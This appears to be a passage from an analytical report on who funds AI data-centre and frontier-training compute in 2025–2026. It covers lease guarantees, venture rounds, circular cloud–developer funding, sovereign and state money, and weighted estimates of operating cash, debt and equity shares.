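Nvidia has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of smaller cloud companies' data-centre leases. It has also agreed to rent up to $36 billion of computing capacity from companies that buy its systems, usually over six years, though they can sell that capacity to someone else if they get a better price. These rental agreements work much like guarantees, because a cloud company can show its lenders that Nvidia will rent the capacity if no one else does. Nvidia says it offers this help because cloud companies and model developers can't get investment-grade financing on the scale they need. It expects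 large cloud providers to continue securing their own sites.

Alphabet guarantees rent as well. Its signed commitments on other companies' data-centre leases rose from $16.9 billion in December 2025 to $48 billion at the end of September 2026, and it had promised another $27.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays and takes over the space, which it could use for its cloud business or to train its own models.

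A table of payers for the Ohio campus should list OpenAI first and Nvidia second, as guarantor. Nvidia would pay only after a default, most likely caused by weak demand for AI, which would also cut Nvidia's sales. The guarantee may therefore be worth less to lenders than Nvidia's present finances suggest. Lenders are still far better off with it than with OpenAI's promise alone, and they might not have financed the site without it. A funding table can't show how much a project depends on a guarantee, so an analyst should list guarantees beside the table, with each one's maximum amount, the event that triggers payment and the date it takes effect.

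## Estimating venture equity, sovereign money and state funding

Patkar and colleagues group private equity, venture capital, sovereign funds and other capital into a single $350 billion line, which they calculate as 30% of the spending their other estimates left unfunded. They warn that sovereign spending is especially hard to estimate. Many other breakdowns omit these sources because the records are poor. Private developers don't have to publish accounts, sovereign funds can invest through other funds, and tax exemptions involve no payment to count.

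Venture equity became much easier to measure in 2026. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic listed in November, so both publish accounts. OpenAI is still private, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked.

### Money announced and money received

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Other investors later brought the round to $122 billion. The money came in stages, so a tally that dated all $110 billion to February would have counted much of it months early. Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the start of August, according to 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026). Nvidia and SoftBank paid their last $10 billion each around the start of October, according to IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%*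 (2026).

OpenAI then went back to investors seeking at least $30 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), but cut its target after AI shares fell. Investors wired $11 billion on 6 November and might add up to $9 billion more, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

| Funding in 2026 | Announced, sought or expected | Received |
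|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, round announced in February | $122 billion | at least $110 billion |
| OpenAI, November round | at least $30 billion | $11 billion by 6 November |
| Anthropic, May round | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| Anthropic, November listing | about $100 billion | $81.3 billion |
| SpaceX, June listing | $75 billion | $85.7 billion |

Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's May round and the expected size of its listing. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the amount the listing raised. SpaceX's total grew because its underwriters used an option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

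The final column adds up to $353 billion, almost half of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capex this year. But venture equity pays for much less than half as much compute as those companies do. Much of the $353 billion is unspent, some of it will pay for rockets, and a substantial part came from companies that sell compute to the developers.

Valuations and the value of existing shares sold, which also appear in funding news, are even less suitable for an estimate. A valuation, such as OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, is the latest share price multiplied by the company's total number of shares, and OpenAI received only $11 billion at that price. When employees or early investors sell their shares, the developer receives nothing.

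Investors can commit much more than they have paid. Amazon agreed in April to put another $25 billion into Anthropic but paid only $5 billion upfront, according to the investment firm InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. An estimate for 2026 should include the $5 billion and anything else Amazon paid that year. Some of Anthropic's funding also came as convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares, so an analyst adding debt and equity totals has to check that the notes aren't in both.

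### How much of the money bought compute

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May but didn't need it to pay that half-year's bills. Its operations generated $3.93 billion in the first six months of 2026, and its capex was $482 million, as Tully found in its prospectus. Payments from customers therefore covered its rent for computing power, its staff and its equipment purchases, with about $3.45 billion left over. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first half-year in which its operating cash flow was positive. The prospectus also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of the convertible notes.

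Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and still held $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tully counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. By either figure, Anthropic has used at most about a seventh of the money it has raised from investors.

Anthropic will need the rest for its computing contracts. Tully adds up $630 billion of them, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. On Tully's figures, the $122 billion plus the proceeds of the listing would cover 46% of the non-cancellable part, and future customers would have to pay for the remainder. So the equity raised in 2026 will mostly pay for compute in later years, if it pays for compute at all.

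Developers spend a large share of their money on staff and other costs besides compute. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Its adjusted operating margin of 19% implies adjusted costs of about $9.4 billion, of which compute made up roughly 60%. That percentage is slightly too high because the adjusted figures leave out the stock Anthropic gives its staff.

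OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts obtained by Where's Your Ed At and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, reports that $19.18 billion went to research and development and $5.73 billion to sales and marketing, but these categories mix compute with salaries. Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, are a better guide to compute spending. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts them at close to half of the $34 billion, or about $17 billion. Some of that may be Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for servers, but OpenAI also had other compute suppliers, so half is a reasonable central figure for compute's share of its costs.

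Spending shifts further from staff towards compute when a model is serving users. *Can AI companies become profitable*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that between August and December 2025 OpenAI spent $4 billion on compute to serve users and $1 billion on the associated staff.

OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion fell $20.9 billion short of its costs, but investors didn't have to supply that much cash. Without non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Those items include shares given to staff, which dilute existing shareholders but don't buy servers, and computing credits from Microsoft, which are an investment made in server time instead of cash.

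SpaceX is different again because it builds and owns data centres. Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists rockets, satellites and AI compute as the uses of the proceeds. *From rockets to data centers* (Yu, 2026), which covers SpaceX's first quarterly results after the listing, puts its AI investment at $15.8 billion and reports that most of its capex went to AI. Satellite customers may have paid for part of that investment, so the attribution rules for hyperscalers apply to SpaceX too.

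### Circular funding

Suppose a cloud company earns $10 billion from its ordinary customers and invests all of it in a developer. The developer spends the $10 billion renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company then buys $10 billion of new servers with the rent. (In practice electricity and staff would use up some of the rent first.)

| Step | Cloud company's cash | Developer's cash | Entry in a careless tally |
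|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers pay | +$10 billion | | operating cash |
| Cloud company invests | −$10 billion | +$10 billion | venture equity |
| Developer pays rent | +$10 billion | −$10 billion | operating cash |
| Cloud company buys servers | −$10 billion | | capex |

The cloud company's accounts show that operating cash covered its $10 billion of capex. A venture capital database shows that the developer raised $10 billion. Adding the two figures gives $20 billion of AI funding, but the only new hardware is $10 billion of servers.

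Treating the two companies as one removes the duplicate, because the investment and the rent become internal transfers and are no longer counted. The combined company received $10 billion from ordinary customers and paid $10 billion to the server maker. The funding table should therefore show $10 billion of operating cash and no venture equity.

If a pension fund puts another $6 billion into the developer, and the developer also spends that on the cloud company's servers, the cloud company can buy $16 billion of new servers. After the internal transfers cancel, $10 billion comes from ordinary customers and $6 billion from the pension fund. The $6 billion is outside equity, but it is also included in the cloud company's operating cash. An analyst who adds it to the venture line must therefore subtract it from the operating cash line. People who remove the investor's own money often forget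 this second step.

The remaining source also depends on how the cloud company paid for its stake. If it sold bonds to raise the $10 billion, bondholders paid for the servers, even though its accounts show enough operating cash to cover them. Amazon, for example, had free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, before counting the cost of buying shares in other companies. Its $50 billion investment in OpenAI raised the amount it had to find from savings, asset sales or outside investors to about $92 billion. Any part of that it borrowed can return as operating cash when OpenAI rents Amazon's servers, which makes Amazon look more self-funding than it is.

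Little of the equity in OpenAI's round clearly came from investors with no other business ties to the company. Amazon and Nvidia supplied $80 billion of the $110 billion that the three main investors paid, and OpenAI announced their investments alongside new computing deals with both. Microsoft also took part. SoftBank, which supplied the other $30 billion, has less direct ties to OpenAI, but it has borrowed to invest in the company, and its own company SB Energy will be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio.

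When a company pays one of its investors, the part of the payment that comes from customers is ordinary revenue, not circular funding. OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its costs in 2025. If revenue covered the same share of every bill, investors supplied about $10 billion of the $17 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft, partly as credits. An analyst tracing money to its source should subtract the cash portion of that $10 billion from Microsoft's operating cash.

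Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX's xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, by the trading platform Augment. On the figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have covered these payments with revenue from customers, so they are not necessarily one developer's venture money funding another's data centres. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan reports, so a single customer's money can enter a cloud company's accounts once as a sale of Claude and again when Anthropic pays for computing power.

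Anthropic's plans will make some of this easier to count. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy its own chips for data centres that other companies operate. Equity spent this way goes directly to a chip maker and appears as Anthropic's capex, without first becoming a cloud company's operating cash.

A low estimate of venture equity's contribution in 2026 is about $16 billion, counting only what developers spent on their own hardware. Nearly all of that was SpaceX's spending, and the figure would be lower if satellite revenue paid for some of it. A high estimate is $127 billion, assuming that SpaceX spent its whole $85.7 billion on AI and that OpenAI spent all $41 billion it received from SoftBank and the November investors on compute. Anthropic adds nothing because its revenue from customers covered its costs in the first half and it still had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in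 the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz.

The range is 2–16% of the $786 billion that Bahure estimated for this year's spending. The true figure is probably in the lower half, because SpaceX also builds rockets and OpenAI received its last $11 billion only in November. The range excludes equity in neoclouds and in property ventures like the one at Abilene.

### Three ways for a sovereign fund to invest

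Direct stakes are the easiest state money to see because the state investor buys shares in its own name. *Elon Musk raises his $75bn in world record listing* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Kuwait Investment Authority each took $1–5 billion of SpaceX stock ahead of the listing. Together, their stakes equal 3–13% of the $75 billion that SpaceX first raised. SpaceX's total already includes this money, so anyone listing sovereign funds separately has to subtract it from the venture line.

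Qatar's sovereign fund chose a joint venture instead. Its AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield in December 2025. The $20 billion is planned over several years. An analyst would need to know how much each partner had paid in and how much the venture planned to borrow before including any of it in an estimate.

When a sovereign fund commits money to a private fund, its name usually doesn't appear in the data. The partnership between BlackRock and Microsoft that planned to raise $30 billion of equity is a partial exception. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of its founders, and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined as an anchor investor in June 2025. Kuwait's amount has not been published, so outsiders can't work out its share. A database that lists the partnership's deals under BlackRock would show them as American private equity.

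Estimates can also go wrong by counting acquisitions as new funding. In its best-known deal, the partnership agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers jointly with MGX and a BlackRock infrastructure business, at a value of about $40 billion. Most of a purchase price like that goes to the previous owners in exchange for existing data centres, and only money that the new owners invest afterwards pays for more of them.

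Sovereign funds also supply private credit. Patkar and colleagues list them, along with insurers and wealthy individuals, among the investors whose money credit funds lend. A look-through table should count the sovereign funds' share of each loan as sovereign money instead of private credit, just as it reclassifies the share that comes from banks lending to credit funds. This is the right table for assessing foreign influence over AI, but most of the data it needs don't exist.

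The visible minimum for 2026 is therefore about $2 billion, the low end of the two SpaceX stakes. The high figure depends on two assumed fractions, neither based on data. If sovereign funds supplied a quarter of Morgan Stanley's combined $350 billion line and a tenth of its $800 billion of private credit, they would provide about $168 billion over four years, or $42 billion a year. The range of $2–42 billion is wide mainly because so little is known about this source, and the low end is certainly too low because it leaves out everything the Gulf states spend on data centres at home.

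### What counts as state funding

Governments support AI compute in ways that look similar in a press release and belong in very different places in the arithmetic.

| Form of support | Example | Does it count as funding for compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $39 billion in the US CHIPS Act for chip factories | not in a data-centre total |
| Public computing centre | JUPITER in Germany, about €500 million | yes, in full |
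| Equity stake | about 10% of Intel for the US government, $8.9 billion | only if the company spends the money on compute |
| Loan | $1 billion from the US Energy Department to restart a nuclear reactor | yes, as debt, if the total includes power |
| Tax relief | $928 million in Virginia's 2023 financial year | no, but it changes other lines |

Adding CHIPS Act grants to data-centre spending would mix two stages of production, as would adding the government's $8.9 billion Intel stake from August 2025. Listing both the original grants and the stake would also count $5.7 billion twice, because that much of the stake came from CHIPS Act grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid.

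The nuclear loan went to the power company Constellation in November 2025, for a reactor at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. Morgan Stanley's split leaves out power, so the loan doesn't belong in it. The loan would belong in a split based on Van Nieuwerburgh's total only if that total covered power plants as well as grid connections.

Tax relief is the largest form of American support for data centres themselves, and the easiest to miscount. Virginia gave up $928 million by exempting data centres from sales tax, according to its legislative auditors. Texas officials raised their estimate of the revenue lost in the 2025 financial year from $130 million to $1 billion. If a state with a 6% sales tax exempts the $5.6 billion of IT equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus, the buyer saves $336 million, and the campus costs $8.2 billion instead of about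 $8.5 billion. Listing the $336 million as a source of funds for the $8.2 billion campus would make its funding exceed its cost. An estimate can include the exemption only if it also raises the total cost to about $8.5 billion.

Relief from income tax works differently because it increases operating cash. Since 2025, American companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they install it. A profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion of federal tax that year at the 21% rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million in the first. The rule gives it an extra $1.68 billion that year, which it repays through higher tax bills over the next four. This is in effect an interest-free loan from the government, but it appears in the accounts only as higher operating cash.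 The money is already in the hyperscalers' cash share, so a separate line would count it twice.

In Europe, state funding is easiest to estimate for public computing centres, since governments buy the machines outright. The EU paid half the cost of the JUPITER supercomputer, and German authorities paid the other half. EuroHPC, the EU programme behind it, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, or €1 billion a year. The European Commission's first plan for much larger "AI gigafactories", in February 2025, was a €20 billion fund. If Europe spent that over five years, it would add €4 billion a year. The Commission's headline figure at the time was €200 billion, but private investors had pledged €150 billion of that.

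China's figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The third phase of its national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, but like the CHIPS Act, it pays for chip making. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, but only what the companies it funds spend on compute would count. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China's AI capex would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government. On those estimates, the state would fund as much as two-thirds of the total.

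The estimate of state funding depends on what counts as the state. The Chinese state owns the country's largest banks and telecom companies. Counting every loan from a state-owned bank as state funding would move most Chinese borrowing for data centres from the debt lines to the state line. The $56 billion may be far too high if only budget money counts.

Direct state funding is close to zero if the estimate covers only American hyperscalers, whose tax relief is already counted in the other figures. In Europe, direct state funding is roughly €1–5 billion a year. A worldwide estimate could run from a few billion dollars to about $60 billion a year, with China accounting for nearly all of that range.

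## Narrowing the estimate to frontier training compute

Morgan Stanley expected private credit to pay for 28% of the world's data-centre spending between 2025 and 2028, but its share of the computing used to train frontier models, such as the next GPT or Gemini, may be different. Most of those data centres will never be used to train a frontier model. They will be used to answer chatbot users' questions, choose advertisements or run other companies' software, and many of their owners raise money quite differently from the few firms that train the most capable models.

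An estimate of who funds frontier training has to start with the developers. It requires knowing each developer's share of the compute used for research and training, and where the money for its compute comes from.

### How much AI compute goes to frontier training

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's theoretical peak speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working AI chips totaled about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter service three months after sale. The five American developers with the most compute used about 6.1 million of them, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is 38% of the world total. If chips enter service six months after sale, the world total falls to 12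 million and the five developers' share rises to 51%.

Smaller developers use some of the rest, as do companies running models that anyone can download. Other uses of AI chips include generating images and video, work in biology and robotics, and selecting what people see on Instagram.

The five developers' own compute also has to be divided, because they use much of it to serve customers.

| Developer | All compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share used for research and training | Research and training compute | Weight |
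|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 63% | 1.0 million | 27% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | about half | 0.9 million | 24% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 60% | 0.7 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | two-thirds (assumed) | 0.7 million | 19% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | two-thirds (assumed) | 0.4 million | 11% |
| Total | 6.13 million | 60% | 3.7 million | 100% |

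On these figures, frontier training took 23% of the world's working AI chips. The last column gives each developer's share of that 3.7 million.

Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished models, were a small share of research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments. A rule that covered only final runs would therefore miss most frontier training compute as defined here.

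### The evidence on training and serving

OpenAI's figures are the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into a number of chips, using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time and the power each one needs. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation, from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 and the market rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million. About $8 billion of that bill was for R&D. The R&D share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI had fewer users to serve, so estimates from that year are now mostly out of date.

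Epoch's total excludes the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might increase OpenAI's compute by a quarter, but it wouldn't change the weight for training because those servers are only used to serve users.

Epoch AI relied on press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. That margin implies $2.7 billion for serving customers, which makes training 60% of a $6.8 billion total. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's draft prospectus later gave compute and infrastructure costs of $7.33 billion. The extra $0.5 billion would lower the training share to 56% if it all went on serving customers, or raise it to 63% if it all went on research.

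The 60% figure can't be applied to 2026, because serving costs must have fallen well below that share of revenue. At 60% of Anthropic's $11.6 billion second-quarter revenue, serving would have cost $7 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the published prospectus that the entire compute bill was only $5.6 billion.

The share of compute spending left for research and training depends heavily on the cost of serving customers. Sacra reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure costs, and warns that these costs cover more than serving customers. If serving took 30% of revenue, it accounted for 52% of that spending and left 48% for research and training. If it took 40%, only 31% was left. Anthropic's headline compute figure is consistent with either split.

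Google and Meta publish even less about their AI divisions. Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 served Google Cloud, but Google Cloud's share includes both Gemini's business customers and outside companies renting chips. Epoch estimates that DeepMind used 46% of Google's working chips, with a plausible range of 32–67%.

Epoch estimates DeepMind's R&D compute at around 1 million H100-equivalents. It infers this mainly from a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and consists mainly of shared AI research. By comparison, OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D that year, including its $8 billion of compute. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate, with DeepMind's training using about 40% of all Google's compute, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. DeepMind's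 total is so uncertain that its weight could be anywhere from 19% to 37% even if every other number in the table were right.

Meta told investors early in 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business, which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. It then hired heavily for its new AI division. Epoch estimates that the division gets about half of Meta's compute, with a range of 33–81%, but acknowledges that this is a guess. The two-thirds in the table for Meta and xAI is also a guess, slightly above the figures for the other three because Meta and xAI have had less success selling their models.

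### How developers get their compute

**Google and Meta** mostly own their chips, which they bought with revenue from advertising and, at Google, cloud customers. Each company allots some of its chips to its AI researchers. When a company's cash doesn't cover all its capex, an analyst also has to decide which division the borrowing paid for. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind's chips were fully cash-funded if Alphabet's cash is assigned to DeepMind first, and 82% cash-funded if Alphabet's shortfall is spread evenly.

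**OpenAI and Anthropic** rent nearly all of their compute. They pay for it with revenue, investors' money and support from their suppliers. The suppliers' support creates the circular funding that makes venture equity so hard to count, and its scale is clearest at Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Each supplier's investment, if paid in full, would equal about a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

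Anthropic's suppliers may also finance the equipment for data centres that other companies will run for it, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Anthropic will lease the equipment for five years, and Forlini puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion before interest. Forlini also lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Dina reports that Broadcom has sought $60 billion of debt to fund the chips, which makes it something close to a lender that is itself borrowing.

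xAI builds its own data centres. Before it became part of SpaceX, it financed Nvidia chips through a special-purpose vehicle, which borrowed to buy them and leased them to xAI. Its compute therefore depends more directly on project debt than that of any other large American developer.

But a company that owns a data centre no longer necessarily trains its models there. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's sites in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. By October, the agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX covered up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. A table for 2026 should list most of that capacity under Anthropic, even though xAI's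 investors and lenders paid for the chips.

Chinese developers differ in how they can fund compute. Alibaba and Tencent, much like Google, own large businesses that can pay for data centres. Z.ai and MiniMax are specialist developers that listed their shares in January 2026. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (awesomecapital, 2026) reproduces Epoch's estimate that R&D compute made up 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025, but OpenAI spends roughly ten times as much on compute as either Z.ai or MiniMax.

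Epoch's list of five leaves out Chinese developers because Epoch has so far concentrated its research on American companies. Suppose Chinese developers did 10% of the world's frontier training and the state paid for two-thirds of their share, the top of the range implied by Bank of America's estimates. State money would then fund about 7% of frontier training worldwide, and the American weights would all shrink by a tenth. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, so the calculations below cover only the five American developers.

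### The weighting formula

The share of frontier training compute that a source of money funds is

share(s) = Σᵢ w(i) × f(i, s)

where w(i) is developer i's share of all frontier training compute, and f(i, s) is the fraction of that developer's compute funded by source s. Multiply the two for each developer, then add the results. If one developer did 60% of frontier training and borrowed half the money for its compute, and another did 40% and borrowed nothing, debt would fund 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

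The fraction f depends on whether "funder" means the company that pays to use the chips or the people who supplied the money to buy them. When a developer rents its chips, these are usually different.

In 2025, revenue covered 38% of OpenAI's costs and 36% of Anthropic's ($4.59 billion of revenue against $12.65 billion of operating expenses). If revenue covered the same share of compute as of other costs, investors paid for the remaining 62% of OpenAI's compute and 64% of Anthropic's. Google and Meta could cover all of their 2025 capex from operating cash if that cash goes to capex before other uses. For simplicity, the calculation treats xAI's revenue as negligible.

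| Developer | Weight | Parent company's operating cash | Developer's revenue | Developer's investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 100% | | |
| Meta | 19% | 100% | | |
| OpenAI | 24% | | 38% | 62% |
| Anthropic | 19% | | 36% | 64% |
| xAI (assumed) | 11% | | | 100% |
| All five, weighted | 100% | 46% | 16% | 38% |

The 46% is Google's weight plus Meta's. The investors' 38% consists of 15 percentage points for OpenAI, 12 for Anthropic and 11 for xAI. It includes money invested by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so it isn't the share paid by venture capital firms.

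Arguably, revenue should pay for serving first, because a developer that stopped serving customers would have no revenue. After paying for serving, OpenAI had about $4.9 billion of revenue left to cover $25.9 billion of other costs, and Anthropic had $1.9 billion to cover just under $10 billion, which is 19% in both cases. Using 19% instead halves the share of frontier training funded by revenue to 8% and raises investors' share to 46%. This method fits a developer that would cut research first if investors withdrew, which was probably true of both companies in 2025.

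Anthropic's finances have since improved. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. If customers now pay for all of Anthropic's compute and nothing else in the table changes, revenue funds 28% of frontier training and investors fund 26%. The labs' weights in the estimate will have changed too, because Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But higher spending doesn't always buy proportionally more computing. Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion included $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices.

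Price differences also matter for the 2025 weights, because these measure computing capacity instead of spending. Epoch thinks an H100-equivalent may cost DeepMind less than half of what OpenAI pays, because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Counting DeepMind's compute at half price would reduce the parent companies' share from 46% to about 38% and raise investors' share to 44%. The capacity weights are better for estimating who makes frontier training possible, and the price-adjusted weights are better for tracing where the money comes from.

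Microsoft bought most of the chips OpenAI used in 2025, while OpenAI's investors helped pay the rent on them. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17 billion that year, slightly more than Epoch's figure for OpenAI's whole cloud bill, so Microsoft must have supplied most of its compute even if part of that sum was a share of revenue. The calculation assumes that Microsoft supplied 80% of the compute and bought all the hardware for it with operating cash. It assigns the other 20% to companies like CoreWeave that borrow 70% of the cost of their chips and cover the rest with equity.

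Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, both of which could still cover their capex from operating cash in 2025. The 60% debt share for xAI is an illustrative figure, set a little below CoreWeave's.

| Developer | Weight | Technology companies' operating cash | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 100% | | |
| Meta | 19% | 100% | | |
| OpenAI (assumed) | 24% | 80% | 14% | 6% |
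| Anthropic | 19% | 100% | | |
| xAI (assumed) | 11% | | 60% | 40% |
| All five, weighted | 100% | 84% | 10% | 6% |

Developers' investors paid 38% of the cost of frontier training in 2025, but equity financed only 6% of the hardware. The shares differ because Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already bought most of the chips with money from office software, online shopping and advertising, and the investors were paying to use them.

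The 84% is probably a little too high. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from CoreWeave and seems to have been its largest customer in early 2026, so borrowed money funded some of the compute that Microsoft passes on. Still, debt's 10% share is far below the 40% that Morgan Stanley's first forecast attributes to private credit, corporate debt and securitised debt. Applying that forecast to frontier training would have overstated its reliance on debt by a factor of four.

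The calculation also covers only chips and servers, while lenders' main connection to frontier training in 2025 was through the buildings. Buildings and power connections make up about 32% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. If landlords owned every building and borrowed 75% of its cost, debt would finance 31% of the combined cost of hardware and buildings for frontier training. If technology companies built a third of the capacity themselves with cash, debt's share would be 23%.

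### A year's rent and the price of the chips

The two calculations also refer to different years. Rent paid in 2025 covers use in 2025, but the chips had to be funded before anyone could use them, and most will work for several more years.

OpenAI's accounts show roughly how large the gap is. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, an average of about 1.25. Its $16.3 billion cloud bill therefore works out at $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 1-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. OpenAI's capacity figures probably count only the power that reaches the computers, so the comparable cost is $49 billion after adding a fifth for power overheads. A tenant would take almost four years to pay that much in rent.

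OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts of compute capacity in 2025. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, that capacity cost $64 billion, about four times the $16.3 billion OpenAI paid in rent. The true cost was probably lower, since some of the chips were older models. Counting only the rent would leave out most of the funding that OpenAI's compute required that year.

Growth makes the mismatch worse. Suppose chips rent for 30% of their purchase price each year, and cloud companies triple their purchases for two years and then stop.

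| Year | Spent on new chips | Rent on all chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | $30 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 | $90 billion | $39 billion |
| 4 | $0 | $39 billion |

Developers' rent can greatly understate frontier AI's need for money in some years and greatly overstate it in others. During the boom, rent is less than half of what the cloud companies spend. In the fourth year, the cloud companies spend nothing, but developers still owe $39 billion in rent.

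For the same reason, dividing AI labs' spending on rented R&D compute by hyperscalers' capex is a poor way to estimate how much of the boom goes to training. It compares a year's use of old and new chips with the full price of new chips, buildings and warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $12 billion on R&D compute in 2025, or 3% of the five hyperscalers' capex of more than $400 billion, but their R&D used about 10% of the world's working AI chips.

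Money spent in one year often pays for training in the next. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that part of the capex above goes to future capacity, and Epoch estimates that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running.

Spreading the purchase price over the equipment's life makes it comparable with annual rent. The IT equipment for a gigawatt of computing costs about $34 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. Over five years that is just under $7 billion a year, about half of the $13 billion rent. The other half has to cover the building, electricity, staff, interest and the cloud company's profit. But an estimate of how much money the industry must raise should include the full $34 billion in the year the buyer pays it.

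This timing also explains why lenders financed so little of the hardware used for training in 2025. Technology companies bought most of those chips between 2023 and 2025, when they could easily pay for them from operating cash. The next generation of hardware will have different owners. Oracle, which borrows heavily, is equipping Abilene for OpenAI, and Broadcom wants to borrow to finance Anthropic's chips.

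An alternative scenario assumes that 80% of OpenAI's new hardware and half of Anthropic's comes from companies that borrow 70% of the cost and cover the rest with equity. The weights and other assumptions are unchanged. Operating cash then finances 60% of the hardware for frontier training, debt 27% and equity 13%. Debt's share almost triples, even though the scenario still assumes that Google and Meta pay cash for every chip, which neither could do in the third quarter of 2026.

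## Calculating how much passes through channels regulators could reach

Debt may soon pay for much more of the hardware used for frontier training than it did in 2025. Much debt financing comes from banks and insurers, which regulators supervise closely, so financial regulation might seem like a way to slow or steer frontier AI.

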